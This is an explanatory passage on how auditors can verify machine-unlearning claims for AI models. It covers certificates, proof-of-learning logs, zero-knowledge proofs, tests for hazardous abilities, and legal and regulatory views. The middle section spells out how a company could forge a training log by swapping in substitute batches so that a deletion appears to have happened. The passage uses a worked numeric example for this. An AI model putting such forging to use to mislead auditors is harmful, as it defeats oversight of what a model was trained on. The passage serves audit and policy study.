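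They suspect that many people who ask for unlearning care mainly about outputs. There is some legal precedent for focusing on outputs. In 2019 the European Union's highest court required Google to stop showing certain links in the versions of its search engine for member states, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. A filter could also block the copy of the teacher's home address on her former pupil's page, which a certificate for deleting her own page doesn't cover.

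Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often enough when the only aim is to control outputs. But a test usually covers a limited set of prompts, and other prompts may bring the information out. Non-disclosure is also not enough if the law requires the company to remove the data's influence, or if people can download the model and change it.

### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor has to work out which claims a company's certificate supports, whatever term the company uses. Suppose the company presents a certificate for deleting the teacher's page, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, and the auditor finds no mistake in the proof.

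| Claim | Does the certificate support it? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's page influences the new model no more than ε and δ allow | Yes | Evidence that the company ran the certified procedure |
| Prompting or fine-tuning the new model reveals no more about the page than the reference model would, within the same limits | Yes | The same evidence |
| The company deleted every page that gives the year | No | A check of how the company searched for the pages |
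| The model can't give the year | No | Direct questions to the model |
| The model can't help anyone with a hazardous task | No | Direct tests of that ability |

The first two rows depend on evidence about the procedure, which is harder to get than it may seem.

### Why the auditor has to check the process

An auditor can't confirm a deletion by inspecting the finished model, because training with a page and training without it can produce the same parameters. Thudi and colleagues show that a record of the whole training run may not be enough either.

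Jia and colleagues designed a method called proof of learning so that developers could prove they had trained a model. The developer keeps a log of the saved parameters, the examples in each batch and the training settings. A verifier starts from one set of saved parameters, repeats the logged step and compares the result with the next saved set. Computers differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the verifier accepts any difference below a set tolerance. To prove a deletion, a company could submit a log in which the deleted page never appears.

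A dishonest company could produce such a log without retraining. It would take the log of the original run and replace the batches that included the teacher's page with batches of other pages that would have changed the parameters by almost the same amount. The saved parameters would stay the same. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

The model that estimates the length of the Ostley bridge has one parameter, w. For a page that gives the length as x metres, the gradient is 2(w − x). If a batch contains the teacher's page, which gives 54, and another page that gives 40, the average gradient is 2(w − 47). Two other pages that give 44 and 50 have the same average gradient for every w. The company can put those two pages in the log instead, and a verifier who repeats the step will get exactly the right result.

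A good substitute batch is harder to find for a large network. Thudi and colleagues drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update came closest to the original batch's. They report that forging is possible for standard models and datasets.

Proof of learning works better against someone who has stolen a finished model, because the thief has to invent a whole log and small errors build up over many steps. A company that wants to avoid a deletion already has a genuine log and may need to change only a few steps.

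Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran, and only if that algorithm allows outside scrutiny. This applies to certified methods too, because the proof is about an algorithm and someone still has to check that the company used it. Suppose two companies leave their models unchanged after a deletion request. One trained its model with differential privacy, so the unchanged model is within the certificate's limits, while the other ignored the request. An auditor who compares each model before and after the request will find no difference in either.

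Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) are more optimistic. In *The Measure of Deception*, they find that good substitutes are rare. Under mild assumptions, they prove that the set of possible substitutes for an example shrinks in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power (d − r)/2. Here d is the number of features in an example, and r is the number of directions in which changing the example barely affects the gradient. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times smaller makes the set 10 billion times smaller. They conclude that auditors could, in principle, detect false claims of deletion.

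This is reassuring only if the data contain no copies. A word-for-word copy of the teacher's page has the same gradient as the original, so an auditor can't tell them apart however small the tolerance. Rounding differences between computers also limit how small an auditor can make the tolerance, unless the company can repeat its run bit for bit, as Abdullah X's system did.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince a verifier that a company did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. A company could still forge the unlearning by correctly processing a substitute batch, so the framework includes defences against two known forging attacks, though a new kind might still get through. In one known attack, the company draws random batches until it finds a good match. In the other, it replaces each deleted example with the most similar one from the same category.

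An auditor also has to check what a certificate compares the model with. In *TrustErase* (2026), a verification authority does the initial training and later makes its own version of the change a provider applies for a requested deletion. It compares the two changes, then the behaviour of the two resulting models. If they match closely enough, it certifies that the provider applied the deletion correctly. Because the authority compares the provider's model with its own altered model, not one retrained without the data, the check itself doesn't establish that the change removes the data's influence.

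*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) groups certified unlearning, repeated training runs and proof systems together because they all depend on a prescribed training method or on records the company has kept. These methods work best when a company plans for verification from the start. If the company trained its model in the ordinary way, an auditor may have only the model to test.

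*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides verification methods into those that examine a model's responses and those that examine its parameters. If Thudi and colleagues are right, neither can prove that a deletion took place, though both can expose a bad one. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), membership inference tests give only weak evidence about language models and lack a valid baseline. To measure such a test's false alarm rate, an auditor would need models trained without the page, the same reference models that are too expensive to build.

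### A person's page and a dangerous ability

Comparing a model with one that never saw the data suits privacy requests fairly well. If the teacher objects that the company used her page without her consent, the company can meet her objection with a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the page. Bogen and colleagues add that in such a case it may not matter if the model can still infer things about her, provided the company had proper consent for the data behind those inferences.

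A certificate applies only to the examples a company puts in the forget set, and deciding which examples a request covers is hard. If someone asks the company to remove photographs of her from its training data, the company has to decide whether that includes family photographs or pictures with her in the background. Gray and Smith note that even a home address can be written in many ways, and a search would have to find them all.

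The comparison with retraining suits dangerous abilities less well, because an auditor wants to know what the model can do, regardless of what data it learned from. Suppose a reference model answers a hazardous question correctly with probability 0.45. At ε = 0.1, a certified model must answer it correctly with probability between about 0.41 and 0.50, so it keeps most of the reference model's ability.

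Bogen and colleagues give several reasons why removing data may not remove a danger. Hazardous knowledge can come from combining harmless facts, so it's unclear which documents to delete. The outcome also depends on what the user already knows. In Ostley, a visitor who has read that the bridge and the cinema opened in the same summer can work out when the bridge opened if the model gives the cinema's opening year, which seems unrelated to the bridge. Someone could similarly use a harmless answer to complete a dangerous plan, and a model's developer can't foresee every such use.

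An auditor therefore has to test the dangerous ability directly. Based on the experiments with filtered models, the auditor could ask questions without answer options, put relevant documents in the prompt, and try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The auditor should also test the model with any search tools that users will have, since a search could supply what the model lacks.

A certificate is still useful alongside such tests, because a low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right prompt. If the company has deleted a large collection of hazardous documents with a valid certificate and a small ε, the auditor can rule out that the model retains much knowledge that came only from those documents. The remaining risk comes from other training data, information that users supply and documents missing from the forget set. Direct tests are the main way to examine these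 sources.

### What regulators and legal scholars have said

In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board published *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report it had commissioned on how to put people's data rights into practice in AI systems. The report carries a notice that its views are the author's and not necessarily the Board's official position, so a company can't cite it as the Board's approval of a method.

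Gray and Smith report that experts told regulators at the July 2025 meeting that both exact and approximate unlearning were still mainly a research subject and that developers did not yet use them routinely. Most developers relied on filters instead. A company could in theory collect deletion requests and handle them at its next scheduled retraining. But one expert expected that, as their models matured, companies might update existing models more often than train new ones from scratch.

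The experts also recommended choosing a test to fit the purpose. If the aim is to stop a model copying a text, the test should look for copying, but if it is to protect someone's privacy, the test should look for facts about that person in any wording. The summary takes no position on whether a model contains personal data. Two of the four academics, A. Feder Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, co-wrote the paper by Bogen and colleagues, so where the summary repeats that paper's points, it is not fully independent support for them.

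In *Forget Me Not?*, the legal scholars Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) advise companies to use exact or certified methods for legally significant deletions, such as those ordered by a court, and to add filters for everyday safety. They think the stronger methods would give a company records it could defend in an audit. They also note that researchers have no agreed test for whether a model has completely forgotten an example.

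This advice would be hard to follow for the teacher's page, because no certified method yet covers the pretraining of a large language model. The company would have to retrain the model, or have prepared for deletions before training it. An auditor could rely on the company's records only if they were protected against forgery.

Hutson and colleagues give two different answers on whether matching a retrained model satisfies the right to erasure. In one passage, they write that a model equivalent to one trained without a person's data would satisfy both the letter and spirit of the law. Elsewhere, they argue that even such a model may keep patterns that reveal something about the person, which would undermine the spirit of the law. The answer depends on whether the right protects people only from the use of their data or also from what can be inferred about them from a model.

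Hutson and colleagues also consider unlearning as a remedy for unlawful data collection. In 2021 the United States Federal Trade Commission ordered the company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with photographs it had kept unlawfully. Hutson and colleagues think that deleting a whole model would be disproportionate if only a tiny part of its data was unlawful, and that unlearning could be a more targeted remedy. But they worry that a company could keep some of the benefit of the unlawful data if traces remained in the model. They also warn that the deletion doesn't reach other models the company has derived from the original, such as a smaller model trained to imitate it. A certificate for the original wouldn't cover those models.

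Bogen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) advise policymakers to accept reasonable efforts instead of expecting perfect results. For example, a regulator might require a company to remove specific data and suppress related outputs, but not impose a huge fine if the model still sometimes produced something similar. Bogen and colleagues also caution against expecting a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing. They compare such a model to a general-purpose computer, which nobody can reliably prevent from ever being used to violate privacy without making it much less useful.

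Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) argues that data protection law doesn't fit the way AI uses genetic data, because the law assumes that a company can find and erase a person's records. A model trained on one person's genome may also make it possible to identify that person's relatives, who were never informed and never consented. Mittal raised a related concern about differential privacy in 2016.

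According to Bogen and colleagues, California's privacy regulators count an inference about a consumer as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of that person. The company can delete an inference it has stored. But if its model can make the same inference again from other people's data, they suggest that suppressing the output may be more appropriate.
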